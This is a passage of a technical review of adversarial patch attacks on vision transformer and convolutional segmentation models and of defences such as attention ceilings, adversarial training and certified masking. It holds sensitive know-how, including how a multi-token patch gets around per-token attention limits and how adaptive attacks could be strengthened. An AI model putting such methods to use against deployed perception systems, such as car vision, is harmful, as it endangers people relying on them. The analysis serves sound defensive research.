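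Shekhar and colleagues also trained the patches differently for the two architectures. To fit SegFormer into memory, they used one image per step for 15 epochs (passes through the training set), compared with six images per step for 30 epochs for the convolutional models. With 2,975 training images, SegFormer's patch received about 44,600 updates and each of the others about 14,900. SegFormer's updates were noisier, so it isn't clear which architecture the difference favoured. Shekhar and colleagues report that the damage had levelled off by the end of training, but PIDNet-L's decline sped up only around epoch 15, so a search can run for a long time before it finds a strong patch.

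Results from Nesti and colleagues give a stronger reason to think that the convolutional results understate the danger. With a patch only slightly larger, they lowered BiSeNetV1's mIoU by 0.18 and ICNet's by 0.12. The patches of Shekhar and colleagues lowered them by 0.06 and 0.035, about a third as much. Those patches had to work across more variation in the scene, and the two groups may have used different versions of the models. Still, a stronger attack might have considerably narrowed the gap between the convolutional models and SegFormer. PSPNet kept 55% of its mIoU under the smaller EOT patch of Nesti and colleagues, the same share that SegFormer kept in the tests by Shekhar and colleagues.

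The PIDNet scores also look odd. Xu and colleagues report 78.6% for PIDNet-S and 80.6% for PIDNet-L on the Cityscapes test set, well below the 86.5% and 90.0% that these models score here with a random pattern in the picture. Shekhar and colleagues may have used weights that were also trained on the validation images. A patch may change fewer of a model's labels in images the model was trained on, which would make PIDNet look more robust than it is.

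The patches hardly transferred between models. No patch lowered another model's mIoU more than 0.0023 below its score with a random pattern, even within the PIDNet family. This is compatible with attention capture, which depends on one model's learned queries and keys, but it doesn't point to attention in particular because patches made for convolutional models were just as specific. Since SegFormer was the only transformer, the experiment couldn't test whether patches transfer from one transformer to another.

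### What the evidence for local damage consists of

Shekhar and colleagues contrast local damage in convolutional networks with distant damage in SegFormer, based on four attacked images, one each for PIDNet-L, ICNet, BiSeNetV1 and SegFormer. In the first three, the wrong labels lie mainly around the patch. In the fourth, SegFormer labels sky and vegetation on the left and at the top as "building".

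The comparison doesn't measure errors by distance from the patch, and it uses a different scene for each model. It also includes one very damaging patch and three fairly weak ones. A patch that removes 5% to 12% of a model's mIoU will usually damage a smaller area than one that removes 45%, whatever the architecture.

BiSeNetV2 would have been the natural comparison for SegFormer, since its losses are similar, but it isn't among the four. Errors in a small area around the patch seem unlikely to remove more than half of its mIoU, though in principle they could by lowering the scores of rare classes. Only a map of the errors could show whether they are confined to that area.

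### Does pooling explain BiSeNetV2?

In BiSeNetV2, a patch can affect labels everywhere in the image if it can distort the network's global average of features. *BiSeNet V2* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes a network with a shallow branch for fine detail and a deep one for context. At the end of the context branch, the network averages the features over the whole image and adds the result back at every position. The output of this branch then also controls how strongly the detail features count.

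Pooling may be necessary for BiSeNetV2's collapse, but it can't be sufficient, because other models with pooling didn't collapse. BiSeNetV1 has global average pooling in several places and lost only 0.06. ICNet has the pyramid pooling of its inner PSPNet and lost the least of all. PIDNet, which also pools context across the image, lost 0.09 to 0.13. Its modules have "attention" in their names, but they weigh its branches against each other at the same pixel, so they don't move information across the image.

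Training may account for some of the difference. The original BiSeNetV2 started from random weights, whereas BiSeNetV1's context branch started from a network trained on ImageNet. Shekhar and colleagues used public versions of both models, which may not have been trained the same way as the originals. Such details can greatly affect how often a patch succeeds. In an appendix to *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, a small patch fooled one version of the convolutional classifier ResNet18 51.3% of the time. Adding a different kind of normalisation raised this to 71.1%, with almost no change in clean accuracy.

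Yu, Gao and colleagues had already trained a version of BiSeNetV2 without the pooling block. It reached 69.0% mIoU on Cityscapes, compared with 69.7% for the same configuration with the block. Because the block adds so little accuracy, attacking both versions would be a fairly clean test of whether the damage spreads through the block.

### One patch for both architectures

In *OmniPatch* (March 2026), Aggarwal and colleagues looked for a patch that transfers between models. They optimised a single patch on SegFormer alone, then on SegFormer and PIDNet-S together, and tested it on four other convolutional models. The patch again measured 200 by 200 pixels. They placed it on or near poles, the class about which SegFormer was least certain, and also tried the centre and random positions. The table gives the loss of mIoU as a percentage of the clean score:

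| Model | Used in training | Centre | Random position | Near poles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer | Yes | 1.6% | 2.5% | 8.8% |
| PIDNet-S | Yes | 4.6% | 6.5% | 16.1% |
| PIDNet-M | No | 5.6% | 7.4% | 14.8% |
| PIDNet-L | No | 5.4% | 7.2% | 16.7% |
| BiSeNetV1 | No | 6.4% | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| BiSeNetV2 | No | 7.2% | 8.6% | 12.6% |

SegFormer lost the least in every position, even though it was the only model used throughout training. It also lost the least with larger patches. When the patch covered 7.6% of the image, SegFormer lost 19% of its mIoU, while the convolutional models lost 25% to 31%. These results fit poorly with the paper's premise that vision transformers are much more vulnerable to patches and are therefore sensitive models to train on. In the paper's example images, every model's errors cluster around the patch, with no sign that the damage spreads farther in SegFormer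 than in the others.

The results differ most from those of Shekhar and colleagues at the centre of the image, where their SegFormer patch removed 45% of the model's mIoU and OmniPatch removed 1.6%. A patch of the same size in the same place can evidently damage SegFormer far more than OmniPatch does. The *OmniPatch* result therefore shows how well SegFormer withstands a compromise patch, but gives little indication of how well it would withstand the best one.

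Joint training is probably the main reason for the difference. A patch that must fool both SegFormer and PIDNet-S can't specialise in a weakness that only SegFormer has. Aggarwal and colleagues also rewarded updates on which the two models' gradients agreed. This lowered PIDNet-S's score from 0.777 to 0.730 but barely changed SegFormer's, which went from 0.681 to 0.678. If SegFormer's main weakness is attention capture, a shared patch might miss most of it. But the training also rewarded drawing SegFormer's attention to the patch, and the damage was still small.

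Because of limited computing resources, Aggarwal and colleagues also reduced SegFormer's input to 75% of its width and height. SegFormer's clean mIoU was 0.743, lower than the 0.812 that Shekhar and colleagues measured with a random pattern in the picture. The patch covered the same share of the image but shrank to 150 by 150 pixels, so the attacker had fewer pixels to control. That could have weakened the attack, but it seems unlikely to explain a drop from 45% to 1.6% by itself.

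Placement can't explain why SegFormer did best, because the models ranked in the same order with the patch at the centre, and the attackers chose the poles using SegFormer's own uncertainty. Placement does make the headline figures hard to interpret, because a patch near poles may hide traffic signs, lights and other small objects that weigh heavily in mIoU. The proper control is a random pattern in the same places. However, the random-pattern scores for four of the convolutional models match those of Shekhar and colleagues to within about 0.0001, so the random patch was probably at the centre. Some of the apparent gain from better placement may therefore come from covering objects.

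OmniPatch still transfers to models that were not used to train it. At the centre, where the comparison is probably fair, it lowered BiSeNetV1's score from 0.706 with a random pattern to 0.669, and BiSeNetV2's from 0.685 to 0.641. These losses are modest but much larger than the near-zero losses that patches trained on one model cause in other models, so the two architectures must share some weaknesses.

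### Alignment with the token grid

Misalignment with the token grid made a small patch less effective against DeiT, so one might hope that it makes printed patches harmless to transformers. Gu and colleagues also computed a patch of 16 by 16 pixels for one position in one image and then moved it. The table gives the percentage of images that it fooled:

| Shift in one direction | ResNet50 | DeiT-small | ResNet18 | DeiT-tiny |
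|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6 | 61.5 | 39.4 | 63.3 |
| 1 pixel | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 2.54 |
| 16 pixels | 0.31 | 8.43 | 0.46 | 29.15 |
| 32 pixels | 0.48 | 4.26 | 0.56 | 18.19 |

Shifting the patch by one pixel ruins the attack on DeiT and ResNet equally, so this fragility isn't peculiar to transformers. It comes from optimising the patch for a single position. On DeiT, unlike ResNet, the patch regains some of its effect when it moves by a whole square and again fills exactly one token. Gu and colleagues call the shifted patch "highly effective", but this overstates the result for DeiT-small, where the attack's success rate is about a seventh of the original. Fu and colleagues also found that a patch made for the central square worked somewhat on neighbouring squares and poorly on distant ones. Position encoding may be the reason, since it means the same pixels give a different token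 elsewhere in the image.

An attacker can avoid the problem by training the patch at many positions. Shao (2023), in *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers*, did so for classifiers, with patches that had to work on any image, at any position, and produce a chosen wrong class. The images measured 224 by 224 pixels. The third column below, which is not from the paper, gives the number of complete 16-pixel squares that the patch must cover however it lies:

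| Patch width | Share of image | Complete squares, at least | ViT-B | ViT-L | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 pixels | 4.6% | 4 | 6.7% | 2.7% | 59.5% |
| 64 pixels | 8.2% | 9 | 69.6% | 64.3% | 96.8% |
| 80 pixels | 12.8% | 16 | 97.1% | 88.7% | 99.6% |

A 16-pixel patch covers a whole token only if it lines up exactly, while larger patches always cover several. This fits the steep rise for both ViT models, although a larger patch would help the attacker anyway.

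Swin was much easier to fool than ViT at the smallest size, the opposite of what the claim about global attention predicts. Shao attributes this to Swin's greater emphasis on low-level features. Swin's tokens are also only 4 pixels wide at first, so a 48-pixel patch covers at least 121 of them. Gu and colleagues found Swin as robust as convolutional networks, but they used a single 16-pixel square computed separately for each image. Which transformer is more robust may therefore depend on the size of the patch and on whether it has to work on many images.

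### Printed and creased patches on transformers

Shao also printed patches for ViT-B on ordinary paper and photographed them beside objects with a phone, indoors and outdoors. The examples include successful attacks from oblique angles and with bent paper. They show that a printed patch can fool a vision transformer, but Shao gives no success rate, and the examples don't show how a convolutional network would perform on the same photographs.

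Cools and colleagues aimed to make patches for clothing. During optimisation, they simulated creases in fabric and changes in angle, size and lighting. The large differences they found between pretraining methods come from digital tests in which the patch covered 30% to 60% of the picture. A patch that large can hide much of a person, and they left the comparison with random patterns to future work, so the covering alone could explain some of the failures.

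They describe their results as transfer from convolutional networks to transformers, but they optimised a new patch for each of the four transformers, so only the method transferred. In their one example of a patch transferring between models, a patch made for one ViT lowered another ViT's confidence from 99.35% to 30.28% on a single image. The two models have nearly the same architecture, so the example doesn't show that a patch can transfer from a convolutional network to a transformer.

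## What defences show about the cause

If captured attention causes remote effects, a model that can't concentrate its attention on an adversarial patch should suffer fewer of them. A defence that limits attention weights therefore also tests this explanation. Yuan and colleagues ran the main experiment of this kind on segmentation models. Their defence weakened the attacks on every model they tried, but it is less clear why. Defences that hide the patch before the model processes the image work whatever the cause is, so they provide little evidence about it.

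### Flattening the softmax

The simplest way to limit attention weights is Smoothed Attention, from *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* by Gu, Tresp and Qin. It divides every attention score by a temperature τ greater than 1 before the softmax:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(Z_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(Z_{ik}/\tau)}$$

Here $Z_{ij}$ is the score between the query of token i and the key of token j. Gu and colleagues tried temperatures τ up to 1.3. With 1,024 tokens and τ = 1.3, a score lead over the other tokens that would normally give one token half the attention weight gives it only 17%. But smoothing doesn't cap the weight a token can receive. A lead that would normally give it 99% still gives it 87%, and an attacker can cancel the temperature by making every lead 30% larger. A network trained with the temperature can also cancel it by learning longer query vectors.

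Smoothing made DeiT classifiers harder to fool and had little effect on their clean accuracy. It also helped LeViT, which combines convolutional layers with self-attention, but the improvement on Swin was "tiny". Gu and colleagues take the effect on DeiT as confirmation that attention causes the vulnerability. The Swin result is consistent with this but adds little support, because Swin was already about as robust as the convolutional networks in their tests and had less room to improve.

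### A ceiling on every weight

The Robust Attention Mechanism of Yuan and colleagues sets a real upper limit. Before the softmax, it replaces each score A with

$$A' = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{A}{1+|A|}+1\right) L, \qquad L = \log\left((N-1)\,\frac{T}{1-T}\right)$$

where N is the number of tokens and T is the largest weight that one token may give another. The fraction A/(1 + |A|) stays between −1 and 1 however extreme the score is, so A′ stays between 0 and L. A key gets the most weight when its own new score is L and the other N − 1 keys have a score of 0. Its weight is then

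$$\frac{e^L}{e^L + (N-1)} = \frac{\frac{T}{1-T}}{\frac{T}{1-T}+1} = T$$

Yuan and colleagues chose T = 0.3 after trying values from 0.2 to 0.6. With 1,024 tokens, L is 6.08.

A single token will often get much less than 30% of the attention weight. The formula turns a score of 0 into L/2, so if the ordinary keys score about 0, an attacker can raise one key above them by at most 3.04, which gives it only 2% of the weight. The patch's key gets close to 30% only if the ordinary keys score far below zero, which depends on what the network learned in training.

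The defence also randomly drops attention weights, setting each one to zero with probability 0.5 after the softmax. Dropout normally runs only during training, but Yuan and colleagues keep it on at test time so that it sometimes removes a token's attention to the patch.

### A patch can cover many tokens

The ceiling limits the weight of each token, whereas a patch can cover dozens of them. Yuan and colleagues don't work out what this means for the patch as a whole, but the arithmetic is short. Their usual 150-pixel patch in the lower right corner covers 81 whole tokens if the image is 512 pixels wide and each token covers 16 by 16 pixels. If all 81 keys reach the maximum score and the other 943 have the minimum, the patch's total share is

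$$\frac{81\,e^{L}}{81\,e^{L} + 943} = \frac{81 \times 438}{81 \times 438 + 943} \approx 0.97$$

So the patch can still capture 97% of a query's attention without any token exceeding 30%. Even in the milder case, where the ordinary keys score about 0 and a single token could get only 2%, the 81 tokens together can get 64%, compared with 8% under equal weights.

Random dropping has a similar weakness. If the patch covers one token, each query has a 50% chance of losing its connection to that token in any given layer and head. But if the patch covers 81 tokens, each query stays connected to about 40 of them. Ordinary tokens lose half their connections too, so the patch keeps roughly the same share of each query's connections.

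The defence should therefore work best against small patches, and Yuan and colleagues' results for SegFormer are consistent with this. With a patch 100 pixels wide, the full defence lowered the Permute score from 31.69% to 13.65%, a reduction of 57%. The reduction was 41% at 125 pixels, 32% at 150 and 23% at 175. The Strip scores show the same trend. These results support the arithmetic but don't prove it, because almost any partial defence might become less effective as the patch gets larger.

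### How much the ceiling helps

Yuan and colleagues tested the two parts separately on SegFormer, with the 150-pixel patch:

| Defence | Clean mIoU | Permute | Strip |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.25% | 49.32% | 40.01% |
| Random dropping only | 48.37% | 46.77% | 37.83% |
| Ceiling only | 48.10% | 34.11% | 23.36% |
| Both | 48.30% | 33.72% | 22.63% |

Nearly all of the benefit comes from the ceiling. Random dropping lowers the Permute score by 2.6 points when used alone, but by only 0.4 points when added to the ceiling.

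The next table compares the full defence with a fixed temperature on five other models:

| Head / backbone | Clean: no defence | Temperature | Ceiling and dropping | Permute: no defence | Temperature | Ceiling and dropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlocal / ResNet-50 | 42.06% | 41.94% | 42.04% | 40.42% | 32.02% | 14.59% |
| Segmenter / ViT | 49.66% | 44.83% | 49.11% | 70.41% | 57.01% | 53.76% |
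| UPerNet / DeiT | 45.37% | 44.14% | 44.65% | 79.16% | 75.09% | 51.70% |
| SeMask / Swin | 49.35% | 45.86% | 48.64% | 30.60% | 22.48% | 18.30% |
| UPerNet / Swin | 47.56% | 47.38% | 46.81% | 22.75% | 18.04% | 14.31% |

The full defence lowered clean scores by at most 0.75 points. The temperature helped less than the full defence in every case, and it lowered Segmenter's clean score by almost five points. On Strip, the full defence lowered DeiT's score from 85.11% to 48.27% and UPerNet with Swin's score from 17.23% to 9.88%.

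These results are good evidence that attention weights affect how well the attack works, since the formula directly changes only those weights. But DeiT with the defence is still more than twice as easy to control as Swin without it. Either the patch still captures attention through its many tokens, or much of DeiT's weakness has another cause.

The defence helped the two Swin models about as much as the others, which is also hard to explain. It lowered their Permute scores by 37% and 40%, compared with 35% for DeiT and 24% for Segmenter. A patch 150 pixels wide can fill an entire window in most of Swin's layers, and a ceiling can't reduce the patch's share of a window that contains nothing else. The ceiling might still help at the edge of the patch, where a window holds only a few of the patch's tokens and those tokens have to influence the ones beside them.

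An appendix table shows that when Yuan and colleagues applied random dropping before the ceiling instead of after it, SegFormer's Permute score was 45.61%, not far below the undefended 49.32%. This is puzzling because the formula should keep every weight below 30% in either order. If the ceiling itself protected the model, the order shouldn't matter this much.

### Fewer chosen labels, but still many wrong ones

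Target mIoU makes the defence look better than it is. Nonlocal's Permute score drops to 14.59%, close to the scores of the models without attention, but the model still labels only 25.57% of pixels outside the patch correctly. It labels 9.10% correctly without the defence and 80.32% on clean images.

SegFormer does even worse. The defence raises its pixel accuracy under Permute from 7.57% to just 13.94%, so about six out of seven labels are still wrong. For UPerNet with Swin, accuracy rises from 41.60% to 49.48%. The defence mostly removes the attacker's control over which wrong labels appear, and prevents far fewer of the errors themselves. Yuan and colleagues show an attacked image in which the defended Nonlocal model keeps most of its correct labels, but the average result is much worse.

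A temperature did nothing for SegFormer by this measure. Its pixel accuracy fell to 3.22%, lower than with no defence.

### The same gain from adversarial training

To connect the improvement to attention, one would want to know whether a defence that leaves the attention formula alone does worse. Yuan and colleagues provide this comparison, although they present it as a contest between methods. Adversarial training shows a model attacked images during training so that it learns to resist them. They used a version for segmentation called DDC-AT and measured mIoU under the untargeted attack on Cityscapes, so higher scores are better here:

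| Head / backbone | No defence | DDC-AT | Ceiling and dropping | All combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlocal / ResNet-50 | 25.49% | 34.78% | 35.56% | 37.81% |
| SegFormer / MiT | 23.62% | 32.88% | 32.67% | 33.52% |
| SeMask / Swin | 37.81% | 49.69% | 50.97% | 52.43% |
| UPerNet / Swin | 35.62% | 48.16% | 48.31% | 50.97% |

The two defences give almost the same protection on every model, but DDC-AT takes about three times as long to train, which is a practical reason to prefer the ceiling. Because DDC-AT achieves this protection without limiting attention weights, the improvement from the ceiling doesn't show that capture was the main problem. Both defences also helped the Swin models more than the models with global attention, which is the opposite of what one would expect if they worked by stopping capture across the whole image.

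Adversarial training may, however, teach a network to spread its attention, in which case both defences would work the same way. In *PatchGuard*, the adversarially trained transformer spread its attention over more tokens than the one trained only on clean images. The small gain from combining the ceiling with DDC-AT also fits a shared mechanism. But the *PatchGuard* model detects anomalies, and nobody seems to have measured how widely DDC-AT models spread their attention.

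A more direct experiment would limit the patch's total share of attention. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026), a paper on robots that act on camera images and instructions, describes a defence that could do this. It looks for image regions that make the picture conflict with the robot's own sense of its position. It then adds a negative number to the attention scores of those regions' tokens in every layer of the visual encoder, so that other tokens stop attending to them.

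Researchers studying segmentation wouldn't need to detect the patch, because they know where they put it. In a plain transformer, tokens exchange information only through attention, so blocking the patch's tokens completely must stop the damage from spreading through the backbone. A more useful test would be to limit the patch to 5%, 20% or 50% of each query's attention and count the wrong labels at each limit. If the patch does its damage by capturing attention, most of the wrong labels should appear only at the higher limits.

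### Attacks that take the defence into account

A defence can also look strong because it confuses the attacker's search. Yuan and colleagues ran all ten of their attacks against defended models, including two that they designed for the purpose. MaxVarDAG adds a term to DAG that increases the variance of the attention weights, and MaxAttnDAG is the version of DAG with an attention term. The table gives the Permute scores of the defended models:

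| Attack | SegFormer | UPerNet / DeiT | SeMask / Swin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAG | 33.72% | 51.70% | 18.30% |
| Projected gradient descent | 37.53% | 57.12% | 19.32% |
| Attention-Fool | 34.12% | 57.03% | 17.20% |
| AutoAttack | 39.14% | 60.37% | 21.07% |
| EOT | 31.28% | 49.42% | 12.98% |
| MaxVarDAG | 30.84% | 37.12% | 18.61% |
| MaxAttnDAG | 31.15% | 39.10% | 14.07% |

An attacker who knows the defence should do at least as well as one who doesn't, because they can ignore the extra knowledge. On DeiT, however, the two attacks that use this knowledge score 13 to 15 points lower than plain DAG. They are poor attacks, so their failure is little evidence of how strong the defence is. AutoAttack, again the strongest attack, gives the best available estimate. Against it, the defence lowers DeiT's Permute score from 84.48% to 60.37%, SegFormer's from 58.43% to 39.14% and SeMask's from 33.94% to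 21.07%.

The special attacks may fail because their extra terms, like Patch-Fool's, use the weights after the softmax, where the gradient starts out weak. The ceiling makes this worse. The slope of the new score A′ with respect to the old score A is

$$\frac{dA'}{dA} = \frac{L}{2\,(1+|A|)^2}$$

which is 121 times smaller at a score of 10 than at 0. The attack's gradient can therefore nearly vanish even when a larger change in the score would still do more damage.

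*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) discusses a technique that could help here. The attacker runs the defended model as it is, but when computing the gradient, replaces the step that hides it with one that passes it through unchanged. None of the ten attacks does this. Attention-Fool comes closest, because its attention term rewards the raw scores directly. It did no better than projected gradient descent, which is some evidence that the defence does more than hide the gradient.

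### Why averaging did not help

Random dropping makes the gradient noisy, because the model drops different weights each time it runs. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) sets out the standard way to attack such a defence, which is to apply EOT to the defence's own randomness: at each step, the attacker runs the model several times and averages the gradients. The EOT attack in the table probably did something different. Yuan and colleagues describe it as averaging over changes to the image, such as rotation, shifts and noise, and don't mention averaging over the dropped weights. This is probably why it is weaker than DAG on all three models. A patch that has to survive rotation and noise is harder to optimise, and surviving rotation doesn't help if the final test doesn't rotate the image.

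Results on the undefended models support this explanation. These models drop no weights at test time, but EOT is also weaker than DAG on them. For DeiT, the Permute score is 79.16% under DAG and 72.09% under EOT.

It is hard to predict how much the proper average would help. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* averages 40 gradients per step to attack a defence that hides random pixels. In *DRIFT* (2025), which is unrelated to the robot study of the same name, raising the number of samples from 5 to 20 lowered a randomised classifier's accuracy under attack by about 6 points with the faintest noise and by about 19 with stronger noise. In *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023), however, averaging made the attack no stronger, which the paper takes as a sign that the ordinary gradients were already reliable.

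In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn that random defences often seem robust mostly because they obscure gradients, and that the usual checks can miss this. For the Robust Attention Mechanism, the risk from randomness is small because dropping adds little once the ceiling is in place, and the ceiling's flat slope is the more serious concern.

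### Hiding the patch instead

Yatsura and colleagues took a different approach with Demasked Smoothing, a defence they introduced alongside their attack on Swin. It hides parts of the image, fills the gaps with an inpainting model (a network that predicts missing content from its surroundings), and runs an ordinary segmentation model on the result. It repeats this with several masks and compares the label maps. For some pixels, it can then prove that no patch up to a given size, which the defender must choose in advance, could have changed the label undetected.

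Defences can offer two kinds of guarantee. Certified recovery means the defended model gives a pixel the same label with or without a patch. Certified detection is weaker because it lets a patch change the label, but the defence is then certain to raise an alert at that pixel.

For recovery, the method divides the image into columns as wide as the largest patch it should resist. With five masks, the first leaves columns 1, 6, 11 and so on visible, the second leaves columns 2, 7, 12 and so on, and each column is visible under exactly one mask. The inpainting model fills in the hidden columns, which make up about four fifths of each picture. The segmentation model then labels the five completed pictures, and each pixel gets its most common label across the five.

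Suppose all five versions label a pixel "road" on the clean image. A patch can touch at most two neighbouring columns, say 2 and 3, so the first, fourth and fifth masks hide it completely. Those three versions are unchanged by the patch and still vote for "road". Even if the attacker fully controls the other two, "road" wins by three votes to two. In general, if a patch can affect at most t masks, the proof needs at least 2t + 1 masks and a unanimous vote. If only four of the five versions had said "road", the attacker might be able to change two of those votes and win, so the pixel would get no certificate.

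Detection hides much less of the image. Each mask covers one vertical strip, and the strips overlap enough that any possible patch fits completely inside at least one of them. For an image 100 pixels wide and patches up to 5 pixels wide, five strips of 24 pixels are enough, starting at pixels 1, 21, 41, 61 and 81. The second strip completely covers a patch at pixels 30 to 34. For example, the model might label a pixel "road" in the clean image and in all five masked versions. If the patch changes the label in the unmasked image to "sky", the model still labels the pixel "road" in the second masked version, and the disagreement triggers an alert.

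The recovery guarantee also applies to an image that may already contain a patch. Removing the patch changes only the pixels in that small region, so the proof covers that change. If the vote on a pixel in the received image is unanimous, that pixel would have had the same label in the clean image. Detection doesn't give this guarantee, because that would require checking the clean image as well.

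### What the guarantees cost

Yatsura and colleagues tested recovery against patches covering up to 0.5% of the image and detection against patches up to 1%, on ADE20K. A certified pixel counts in this table only if its label is also correct:

| Model | Undefended mIoU | mIoU with recovery | Certified, recovery | Certified, detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT-B | 53.08% | 24.92% | 46.22% | 63.55% |
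| Swin-B | 48.13% | 22.43% | 46.14% | 61.44% |
| PSPNet | 44.39% | 19.17% | 44.90% | 60.57% |

Recovery more than halves each model's clean mIoU, because the model has to label scenes that are mostly invented. The loss is largest for small objects. For the average class, BEiT-B's labels are correct and certified on only 13% of the pixels, compared with 41% for classes such as road and sky that fill large parts of an image. Detection leaves the model's labels unchanged, but its false alert rate on clean images is about 20%.

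The method depends heavily on the inpainting. In a test with Swin on 200 images, when Yatsura and colleagues left the hidden parts black, the certified share for recovery fell from 47% to 19%. Vertical columns also work better than horizontal rows, probably because a column usually contains some sky, buildings and ground.

Processing the 2,000 validation images on five graphics cards took about 1.2 hours for recovery and 2 hours for detection. On a single card, that is roughly 11 seconds per image for recovery and 18 for detection, which is far too slow for a moving car.

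### Why the certified shares don't rank architectures

Comparing models' certified shares for detection doesn't test their vulnerability to patches, so it can't show whether attention makes a difference. Swin and PSPNet have nearly the same share, 61.44% and 60.57%, and BEiT-B, which has global attention, has the highest.

Yatsura and colleagues calculate these shares on clean images, without running an attack. A pixel qualifies if the model gives it the same correct label in every masked version. The share depends on the model's accuracy and on how consistently it labels inpainted images. The proof allows for the model mislabelling every pixel in any version where part of the patch is visible, so a model that did this would have the same certified share.

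The three models' false alert rates also differ by at most 0.3 points, so the small differences in the detection column mostly reflect their clean accuracy.

Some older certified defences for classifiers depend on the architecture. They use networks such as BagNet, in which each output depends on only a small region of the image, called its receptive field, so a patch can corrupt only a few outputs. The guarantee comes from limiting the receptive field, and it would hold even if attention mixed the information inside each region.

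### Newer defences for classifiers

Recent defences have mostly returned to image classification. *STRAP-ViT*, from March 2026, alters the few tokens whose statistics differ most from those of clean images before they reach the first transformer layer. It uses a random combination of three operations, such as shrinking extreme values, so that an attacker can't prepare for a particular one. Against a 40-by-40-pixel patch, the defence raised ViT-B's accuracy on ImageNet from 3.6% to 78.8%, close to the 80.5% the undefended model reaches on clean images.

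According to the paper, altering the tokens over half of the patch is enough for the defence to work. This is surprising if the patch works by capturing attention, because the unaltered half could still capture it. Perhaps the patches in these tests needed their whole pattern to work. An attacker who prepares for the defence could spread the attack over more tokens, but the paper's own adaptive attack lowered accuracy by no more than 15%.

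The results may not be fully reliable, because one of the accuracies for DINOv2 is 100.3%, and three of the four rows for multi-patch attacks repeat the figures for a different, single-patch attack.

*Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) also defends against several patches at once. It adds a median filter to the transformer to suppress corrupted regions. With four patches each covering 1% of the image, the model correctly classified 46.3% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 79.8% of clean ones. Like *STRAP-ViT*, the filter tries to remove the patch's content, so its success doesn't show whether the content did harm by capturing attention or in some other way.

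*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) builds on Yatsura and colleagues' idea of certifying images that may already contain a patch. Earlier masking methods for classifiers couldn't do this once a patch had changed the prediction. MRCert first tries hiding every possible pair of regions. If the predicted class never changes, it keeps that class. Otherwise, it looks for a region to hide so that the prediction stays the same when any two more are hidden, which suggests that the first mask has covered the patch. In either case, it issues a certificate only if the prediction also stays the same under one further mask.

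On ImageNet, MRCert's clean accuracy was 81.3%. When a 16-pixel patch made the undefended classifier misclassify an image, MRCert returned the correct class with a certificate 35.1% of the time, while PatchCURE, the earlier method in the comparison, never did. With 32-pixel patches, MRCert did so 24.8% of the time.

Neither *STRAP-ViT* nor *MRCert* covers segmentation. Extending MRCert would be difficult because a segmentation model also has to label the pixels behind the masks. Demasked Smoothing fills in those pixels by inpainting, but it loses half its accuracy even with one mask at a time, whereas MRCert combines up to four.
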